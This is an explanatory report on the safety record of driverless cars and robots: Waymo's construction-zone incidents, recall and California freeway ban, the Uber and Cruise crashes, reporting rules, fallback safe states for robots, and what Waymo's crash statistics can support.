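Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars were warned of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

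Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a construction zone with police behind it. "There were lights going on", he told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), and the car sped up. He thought they were going to die.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the remedy was still under development on 17 June, although Waymo had started updating cars the day before. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the software by 29 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July,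 first in Phoenix, as *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

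California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. A company spokesperson said the encounters on Route 101 had not involved "any injuries or collisions" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

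Both statements can be true, because Waymo described the actual severity and the DMV acted on the potential severity. But the lack of collisions is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. The recall report and the DMV's statement together describe 16 cars that entered closed lanes in April, May and November. If each entry had a 17% chance of ending in a collision, 16 in a row would still end without one about one time in twenty, so the record cannot rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% confidence level. The entries were also not independent, because several cars went wrong on the same day in the same area. They fall on only four dates, and if each date counts as one trial, the record cannot rule out even a 50% chance of a collision per date.

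The true chance is probably far lower, since a car may well brake for a worker it detects, whatever lane the car is in. But an entry shows whether the car will brake only if someone is in its path. Because crews were in the lanes and the problem recurred four months after the fix, the DMV had good reason not to wait for an injury. The ban may create other risks if it pushes trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians, but nobody has published an estimate of those risks.

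### Do minor incidents predict severe accidents?

The idea that minor accidents reveal how to prevent severe ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who analysed records of workplace accidents at an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They argue that minor and severe accidents have the same causes and occur in a stable ratio, so a company that reduces the minor ones will also reduce the severe ones, without having to wait for a death before it acts.

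If this is right, it is very useful for driverless cars, because severe accidents are too rare to learn from quickly. Reed cites a 2019 British rate of one person killed or seriously injured per 13 million miles driven. A small fleet of shuttles might take many years to drive that far, but it will brake hard and break traffic rules every week.

The evidence that minor incidents and serious accidents share causes is mixed. In the 100-Car Study, an American project published in 2006, researchers fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded about two million miles of ordinary driving. They counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. Reed takes the resemblance between these counts and Heinrich's triangle as a sign that near misses may help to predict collisions. The reasoning is sound for many near misses, since a near-crash is often a crash that a driver avoided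 by braking. He also cautions, in a footnote, that causes may differ greatly between levels of severity.

A low rate of minor injuries does not show that the risk of a severe accident is low. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The site's rate of personal injuries had been low, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers had put too much trust in it. The explosion happened after a distillation tower was overfilled, which has different causes from injuries such as slips on stairs.

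The ratio is steady in some places, but it is not the same ratio everywhere. Heinrich's was 1 to 29 to 300. The 100-Car counts work out at about 1 to 11 to 120, and they start from crashes of any kind instead of major injuries, so the two triangles don't measure the same thing. Any classification in which the bottom class is the easiest to qualify for will produce a triangle of some sort. The British road figures that Reed gives are more informative because the categories stay the same from year to year:

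| Year | Deaths | Serious injuries per death | Slight injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,784 | 16.6 | 72 |
| 2019 | 1,752 | 16.2 | 70 |
| 2020 | 1,460 | 15.1 | 63 |

The ratio of slight injuries to deaths hardly changed between 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the pandemic changed who was driving and how, and slight injuries fell by 25% but deaths by only 17%. A forecast based on the ratio would have correctly predicted a fall in deaths but underestimated the number of deaths by about 150, which is a decent result for a whole country. A new machine with no deaths on record has no such ratio, and using Heinrich's would be a guess.

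The last step, from fewer minor incidents to fewer severe ones, is the weakest. Two of the Waymo faults arose partly because the software was avoiding something less dangerous, or at least different. A feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses, a minor offence, sent them past stopped school buses. On the freeway, cars drove between the cones partly because the software gave too much weight to other hazards. Similarly, making emergency braking more sensitive will prevent some collisions but can also cause needless stops. Reed describes a shuttle in Utah that made one in 2019 and threw a passenger to the floor, bruising and cutting their face. A company can also lower its count of minor incidents by recording fewer of them.

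The inference from minor to severe does hold when both lie on the same causal path, that is, when the severe accident is the minor one plus some circumstance that the machine does not control. For closed lanes the path can be written as a product:

expected collisions with workers = entries into closed lanes × chance that a worker is in the car's path × chance that the car fails to avoid the worker

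In an invented example, a fleet enters closed lanes 100 times a year, a worker is in the way on one entry in 20, and the car fails to avoid the worker in one in 50 of those cases. The fleet then averages 0.1 collisions a year, or one every ten years. If engineers halve the number of entries and the other two rates stay the same, they halve the collisions. Heinrich's conclusion therefore holds in this example without any universal ratio. But counting entries measures only the first of the three factors. To estimate how often the car fails to avoid a worker, an investigator needs other evidence, such as closed-track tests with dummies.

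The inference fails when the paths are separate. The child in Santa Monica would still have been hit if Waymo's cars had never passed a school bus, because there was no bus and the car was not ignoring a signal. Even the bus incidents did not all follow the same path, since one began with a faulty prediction and another with a remote assistant's mistake. An engineer who wants to know whether a fix worked has to count the incidents on each path separately.

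### What companies should have to report

The main American reporting rule, the Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, covers crashes. Under its 2025 amendment, companies must report the more serious crashes within five days, including any in which a car hits a pedestrian. They must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The rule worked as intended after the collision in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed the required report five days later. According to NHTSA's file, that report prompted the investigation.

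Reporting is much weaker for events without a crash. NHTSA learned about the school bus incidents from the media. When Waymo recalled its freeway software, federal data contained only four incidents on or near freeways in the Phoenix area. None involved a construction zone, although six cars had entered freeway construction zones there in April. The reporting order did not cover these six cases because the cars had hit nothing.

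Reed's taxonomy, written for the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, would have covered all of these events, but it is a proposal for slow driverless vehicles and has no legal force. Besides collisions, it has six types of event. In a near-collision, somebody has to brake or swerve sharply. A safety critical event requires a milder evasive response, and in a proximity conflict the vehicle passes far too close to someone but nobody reacts. A non-conflict critical incident is a risky action with nobody near, such as drifting into an empty oncoming lane. The last two types are traffic violations with and without direct consequences for safety. The table applies both schemes to the Waymo cases. The potential severities are rough judgements on the working scale.

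| Event | Actual severity | Potential severity | What prevented worse harm | Reed's type | Reportable under the US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car passes a school bus in Austin, January 2026 | 1 | 3 | Probably that no child was in its path | Safety-relevant violation | No |
| Cars enter closed lanes on Route 101, November 2026 | 1 | 3 | Not established | Safety-relevant violation or non-conflict critical incident | No |
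| Car tries to pass a traffic break, November 2026 | 1 | 3 | An officer swerved in front of it | Near-collision | No |
| Car strikes a child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | 2 | 3 | Hard braking and a few metres of distance | Collision, level 4 | Yes |

Reed's scheme also has a gap. It sorts events by what the vehicle did and how sharply somebody reacted, so a light brush against a kerb counts as a collision, while driving past a school bus counts only as a violation, which ranks lower. An official who worked down the list until the budget ran out would investigate the kerb contact but never reach the school bus incident.

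A good rule would keep the American duty to report crashes and extend it to near-collisions and to a short list of violations that could cause severe harm, even when no crash results. These would include passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane, running a red light or ignoring police who are directing traffic. Brushed kerbs and blocked junctions can go into a quarterly total.

For each event on the list, the company should report the speed, who was nearby and what prevented harm, because nobody can estimate the potential severity without these details. It should also report the software version, any advice from a remote assistant, and the kind of error. Reed distinguishes errors of perception (the system missed or misread something), decision (it chose the wrong action) and action (it carried out the right one badly). The company should also report how many miles its cars drove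 and, for school buses, how many stopped buses they met. With those two numbers from before and after November 2025, NHTSA could have quickly worked out whether Waymo's update had lowered the rate.

Such a rule would cost money, and it would make companies that monitor their cars closely look worse, because they would report more incidents than companies that don't. Reed raises a related problem with automatic detection, where a low threshold gives investigators too many trivial events to review and a high one misses important events. A list of named violations is less prone to this because outsiders can check it. Austin's school buses carry cameras on their stop arms, and highway crews know when a car has driven through their cones. If a regulator also collects those reports and compares them with the company's, it will find incidents the company didn't report.

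## What keeps a failure within one machine and one event

Containment is whatever limits a failure to one machine, one place and one event. A software crash in a welding robot in mid-swing usually spoils a car door, while the same error in a car on a freeway can kill people in several vehicles. The severity differs because of what surrounds the software.

### A robot behind a fence

Consider a robot arm that lifts hot castings out of a machine in a car-parts factory, inside a steel fence with one gate.

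Limits on energy and speed restrict how hard a robot arm can hit someone. A 5 kg load moving at 10 metres per second carries 250 joules. At 0.25 metres per second, the usual limit when a technician moves the arm from inside its safety fence, the load carries 0.16 joules, 1,600 times less. During normal production the arm can run fast because the fence keeps people out and opening the gate stops the arm.

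Limiting where a machine can move and how long it can run limits the damage a fault can do. A robot arm bolted to the floor can't hit anything beyond its reach, and a timer stops it if one cycle takes too long. The controller also has to detect the fault, so it compares each joint's position with the intended one and halts the arm if they differ by too much.

The arm then needs a safe state, which for this robot is power off and brakes on. Springs clamp the brakes when the current stops, so the arm stays put without electricity or software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call such a machine fail-passive. Their benchmark is a Siemens emergency-stop design in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. The pair is estimated to fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours.

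The fence is the most valuable of these protections because it doesn't depend on the robot. Even if the software gets everything wrong, the robot can't reach people outside the fence.

### What changes without the fence

Without a fence, sensors and brakes have to keep people and robot apart. A sensor detects someone approaching, the controller orders a stop, and the arm has to be still before she reaches it. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the sensor's detection line and the danger:

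S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. A robot that stops in 0.3 seconds needs about half a metre of separation plus C, while one that takes 1.3 seconds needs more than two metres.

The protections now depend on one another. A faster arm usually takes longer to stop, so it needs more distance from people. If the sensor misses a person, nothing else keeps her away from the arm.

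Engineers can make a robot so slow and weak that contact does little harm, or they can let it run fast and slow it down when someone comes near. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has firmer rules for this. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), these include continuous monitoring of speed limits and software limits on where a robot may move.

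Mantis Robotics (2026) claims to sell the first high-speed arm certified to work without a fence. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the arm's tip could cover its full 0.9-metre reach in about a tenth of a second, so the robot has to detect a person and slow down well before they come within reach. The certificate is evidence about the design, but only an injury record from real factories would show how well the arm works there.

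A robot on wheels or legs also lacks the bolts that hold a fixed robot in place. A software boundary can confine it instead, but only while the robot's estimate of its position is accurate.

### Deaths and injuries around robots at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the most detailed American count of deaths involving robots. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. Thirty-five of the dead were men, and 32 worked in manufacturing. Stationary robots were involved in 34 cases and mobile ones in seven. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

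At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The task is recorded in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs can take a worker inside the fence, where separation no longer protects them. The main protection left is the safe state. Factories rely on a procedure called lockout, in which the worker switches the machine off and padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on.

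Three accidents show how safeguards can fail. In 1979, in the first robot-related death in the United States, an arm that fetched parts struck a man in a car plant and kept working. Nobody found him for half an hour, so nothing had detected that the robot had hit a person. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off its power. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, according to *Robotics*, a web page of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. In a later case, a laser-guided forklift restarted while a worker was removing debris from it, and crushed the worker.

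The count of 41 is probably too low. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that the federal institute that employs him had earlier found 61 deaths for the shorter period 1992 to 2015. The two counts may use different definitions of a robot, since there is no agreed one.

Deaths stayed between seven and nine in every five-year period from 1998, while annual robot installations in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed that trend, each robot became much less likely to kill someone. But the record provides little evidence about newer kinds of robot. CDC's overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, still relies on Layne's figures.

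*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, examined severe injury reports submitted to OSHA and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents with 66 injuries, and mobile robots in 23 accidents with 27 injuries. The researchers recommend measures to limit finger amputations, as well as guards and sensors that detect individual limbs. A sensor that detects only a whole person at the gate will miss a hand in the gripper.

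The largest set of injury claims shows that most robot injuries are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, and in 85% of them the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. One claim was for a death. Six were for permanent total disability and accounted for about half of the total cost. Many claims were for injuries in which the robot didn't hit anyone, with 222 for strains and similar injuries and 114 for falls, slips and trips.

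Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. The researchers suggest that better safety standards may partly explain the drop. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of claims whether robots became safer or fewer people worked near them. It is also risky to use these data to judge how well cages work. The claims involved 336 robots without a cage and 150 with one, but the records don't show whether another 590 had one, and nobody knows how many hours people spent near each kind.

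Robot injuries in South Korea were also concentrated in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators there between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

A robot without power can still hurt someone. The robot was unpowered in 202 of the Ohio claims, which could range from a bumped head to a falling arm. A technician who sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC in 2025 alleges that in 2023 he was helping to remove a motor from a robot when its arm suddenly swung free and knocked him unconscious. If he is right, the energy came from the arm's counterbalance, which still stores energy when the motors are off.

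Humanoid robots are too new to have a comparable record, and the American injury codes that Layne used had no separate category for robots of any kind. Most public information about individual failures comes from videos and lawsuits. In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the refrigerator account is accurate, the event was level 1 on the working scale, with a potential severity of level 3.

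### Robots that fall without power

An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A small model such as the Unitree G1 weighs about 35 kg, and its fall would release roughly 200 joules, nearly the energy of the fast 5 kg load carried in the fenced cell.

The robot's safe state is therefore to stand still, which requires power, working sensors and software that keeps it balanced. Stopping too abruptly can topple it. If the command to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand.

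Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how much of such a stop engineers could certify with existing methods. They had a G1 move one-inch cubes between two workstations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop. Existing methods cover everything up to the sending of the command, but not the robot's response, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails and the onboard computer isn't built for safety functions.

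The researchers interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. It came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. For a stopping time of 1.3 seconds, the distance formula requires more than two metres between the curtain and the robot, which is longer than the cell's shorter side. A robot walking towards the person needs even more.

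In some positions a humanoid cannot stop safely at all. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a probability for every state x of the robot, meaning its posture and motion at one moment:

V(x) = the chance that the stopping routine, started in state x, brings the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint on the way

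A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. Testing the stopping routine on a real robot would wreck the robot, so the researchers load states recorded from a real G1 into a simulator, run the routine from each one and note whether it succeeds. They train a neural network on the results to estimate V(x) while the robot works. Since most states are easy to stop from, they concentrate on states near the boundary and states where the network's estimates are wrong. When the estimate drops below the threshold, the monitor triggers a stop before the robot gets into a worse position.

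This rightly requires the robot to keep an emergency stop possible at every moment. The dangerous error is for the network to label a state stoppable when it isn't. Ding, who worked on both papers, and his Siemens colleagues accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk but say that it alone doesn't provide an argument a certifier could accept.

No international standard for these robots is finished yet. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies comment on. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and a second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), the standards director of the American automation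 industry's trade association expects publication in about May 2028.

Manufacturers aren't waiting for it. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory standard, but it deals with matters such as privacy and emotional dependence on robots. China also has a broader national framework of humanoid standards with a section on safety and ethics, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*, but a framework is not a pass-or-fail test for falling robots. For now, a factory that wants a humanoid can put it behind a fence, but that removes much of its appeal.

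### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an employee at the wheel as backup. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software did.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

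With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such a situation, to avoid emergency braking after false alarms. The employee was supposed to take over during that second. According to the NTSB, she had been watching a television show on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

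A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. At the braking rate assumed earlier for Santa Monica, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph, so braking 1.4 seconds before the impact would have stopped it in time. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have been slightly too late to stop the car, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph and the energy to roughly a fifth. Herzberg would also have had a little longer to get out of the way.

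Uber had already removed other protections, each for an engineering or business reason, leaving one bored employee as the last safeguard. It disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars a few months before the crash.

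The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. It is debatable whether her failure should rank above Uber's, since Uber could have predicted that someone who rarely has to act will stop paying attention.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

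On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The taxi had barely begun to slow when it hit her at about 19 mph, and it stopped with her underneath. It then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, which puts the accident at level 2.

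Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to leave the lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because of an apparent fault at a wheel, which was spinning against her leg.

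Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but in this case it added to the injuries from the first impact. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because officials said it had withheld footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

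The change makes sense for a car that may have a person underneath, but it cannot be a rule for every situation. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and so does one that is blocking a fire engine. The correct fallback depends on facts the car has to perceive, often just after a crash has damaged its sensors or put something where they cannot detect it.

### When there is no safe state to reach

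Containment works only if a safe state exists and the machine correctly identifies it and reaches it before the harm occurs. The casting robot meets these conditions with springs and switches. In Tempe, the car could have stopped in time if its software had identified what it detected earlier. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, but its software selected the side of the road as a safer place.

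The fallback therefore needs as much testing as normal operation. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation. Developers are asked for evidence on fallback modes as well as normal ones. The workshop's examples also show that what counts as a safe state depends on the setting. An underwater inspection robot surfaces when its battery runs low or a fault occurs. A firefighting drone flies back to its starting point or lands at once when its battery is nearly empty. These responses could be dangerous if there is a boat above the robot or a crowd below the drone.

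An aircraft in flight has no safe state, because it comes down if its engines and controls stop, and the people on board cannot get off. An airliner that loses one of its two engines over an ocean may be three hours from a runway, so the other engine has to keep running until the plane lands. A surgical robot holding a blood vessel closed cannot safely let go, and a missile cannot stop in mid-flight. Engineers have to keep the essential functions of such machines working through a failure. They use duplicate engines, sensors and computers, which help only if the same fault doesn't disable all the copies at once.

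## What the crash record of driverless cars can prove

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mainly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. This is the longest record for which both crashes and miles are public. It supports a strong claim about injuries and a weak one about deaths, but gives almost no information about accidents that would kill many people at once.

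### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The main figures come from Waymo itself. On its Safety Impact hub, the company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns below follow from the reductions it reports.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
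|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |

A crash counts no matter who caused it, and an injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark by taking the crashes that police recorded in the counties where its cars operate and dividing by the miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which matches how a robotaxi fleet's crash rate is calculated. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. For the whole United States in 2022,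 the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the first figure would understate the human crash rate by about 40%.

The researchers then adjust the benchmark in two ways. Since October 2024, according to the hub's release notes from Waymo (2025), they have weighted it by where the company's cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They also correct the any-injury benchmark for crashes not reported to the police. A federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the police count by 0.68. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

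### Checks and criticism

Waymo's researchers have published two earlier analyses using this method in a peer-reviewed journal. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. In the second, Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. Rear-end crashes fell much less, to 88 from an expected 169. Peer review is a check on the method, but the people who ran the analyses worked for or with Waymo.

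The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes reported to NHTSA from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered "definitely" or "possibly" for 159 of the 736 crashes, and 64 of those 159 involved driverless Waymos. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo therefore had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its worst result was in Austin, where its rate was 3% higher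 than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The IIHS researchers made their own judgements, but they relied on Waymo's mileage and on Waymo's accounts of its crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while theirs is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, but without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, since Waymo's cars work mostly in the dense city and the IIHS average covers the whole urban area around it. Weighting by location is sensible, but it affects the result so much that a sceptic should check it first, and Waymo publishes the data needed to do so.

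A comparison that is deliberately harsh on Waymo gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, which includes injuries too slight for most people to report, is still 55% lower than the IIHS's uncorrected human rate of 1.49.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which leave fewer people to injure. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 25 of those 31 only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people inside. Having fewer people aboard benefits those who would otherwise have been there, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The airbag figures show a similar reduction and are more useful here, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

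Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the average human driver is far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept the point, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and they say a lower crash rate does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo cites a stricter comparison, based on insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

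*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more someone hit it from another direction. The crashes in which the Waymo was most likely to have made a mistake mostly involved it stopping in the wrong place.

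One such stop happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car wasn't cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people had back pain. The hub leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched, so the same rule applies to human drivers. But if driverless cars stop in traffic lanes more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the harm they cause.

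### What three serious crashes can support

Waymo gives its serious-injury result as a percentage, but the rates for each city imply a count of three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. With the same cars and the same luck-dependent traffic, it could easily have been one or six. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet averages m events over some distance, the chance of exactly k events is:

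P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

For a count of 3, the 95% interval for m runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The chance of seeing three or fewer serious crashes if the average were 8.8 is 2.5%, as is the chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.6. Dividing both ends by the 58 expected crashes puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Even at the upper end of that range, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the advantage to disappear.

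That interval accounts for chance but not for counting errors, and the count of three serious crashes may be too low. Teoh and colleagues found two crashes of driverless Waymos up to the end of 2024 in which the worst injury was serious, according to the federal report. Two fatal crashes followed in 2025, bringing the total to four. The counts probably differ because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With five serious crashes instead of three, the upper end of the interval would be 11.7 and the reduction would still be at least 80%.

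Delays in getting police reports matter most for recent months. Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in its March update, at 170 million miles, and 94% in its June update, at 220 million. Both percentages also fit a count of three, so the company seems to have added no serious crashes in its latest 100 million miles, where the benchmark rate would give about 21. The driving is excellent either way, but some serious crashes may be missing from the count because their police reports have not arrived.

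The count of serious crashes will probably rise. On 26 July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, according to the federal report summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a woman's injuries in the same crash as critical. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this one should count as serious even though the other driver hit the pedestrian before reaching the Waymo.

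### Other companies

Nobody can calculate similar rates for Waymo's American competitors, because they don't publish enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. These counts include crashes with a test driver aboard, and they can't show which company was safer without the miles each one drove.

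Tesla reported two injury crashes of its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Understanding AI could conclude little more, because Tesla redacts almost everything important in its reports, including the description of what happened. Safe Self Drive notes that Tesla also publishes collision figures for supervised driving, calculated by its own method. Those figures measure the driver and the software together, so they can't be compared with Waymo's.

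Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Crash data from those miles would be a very useful second record, but the Chinese government publishes none. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about crashes.

One company's record is poor evidence about another's. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, although both companies had driven about a million miles or less.

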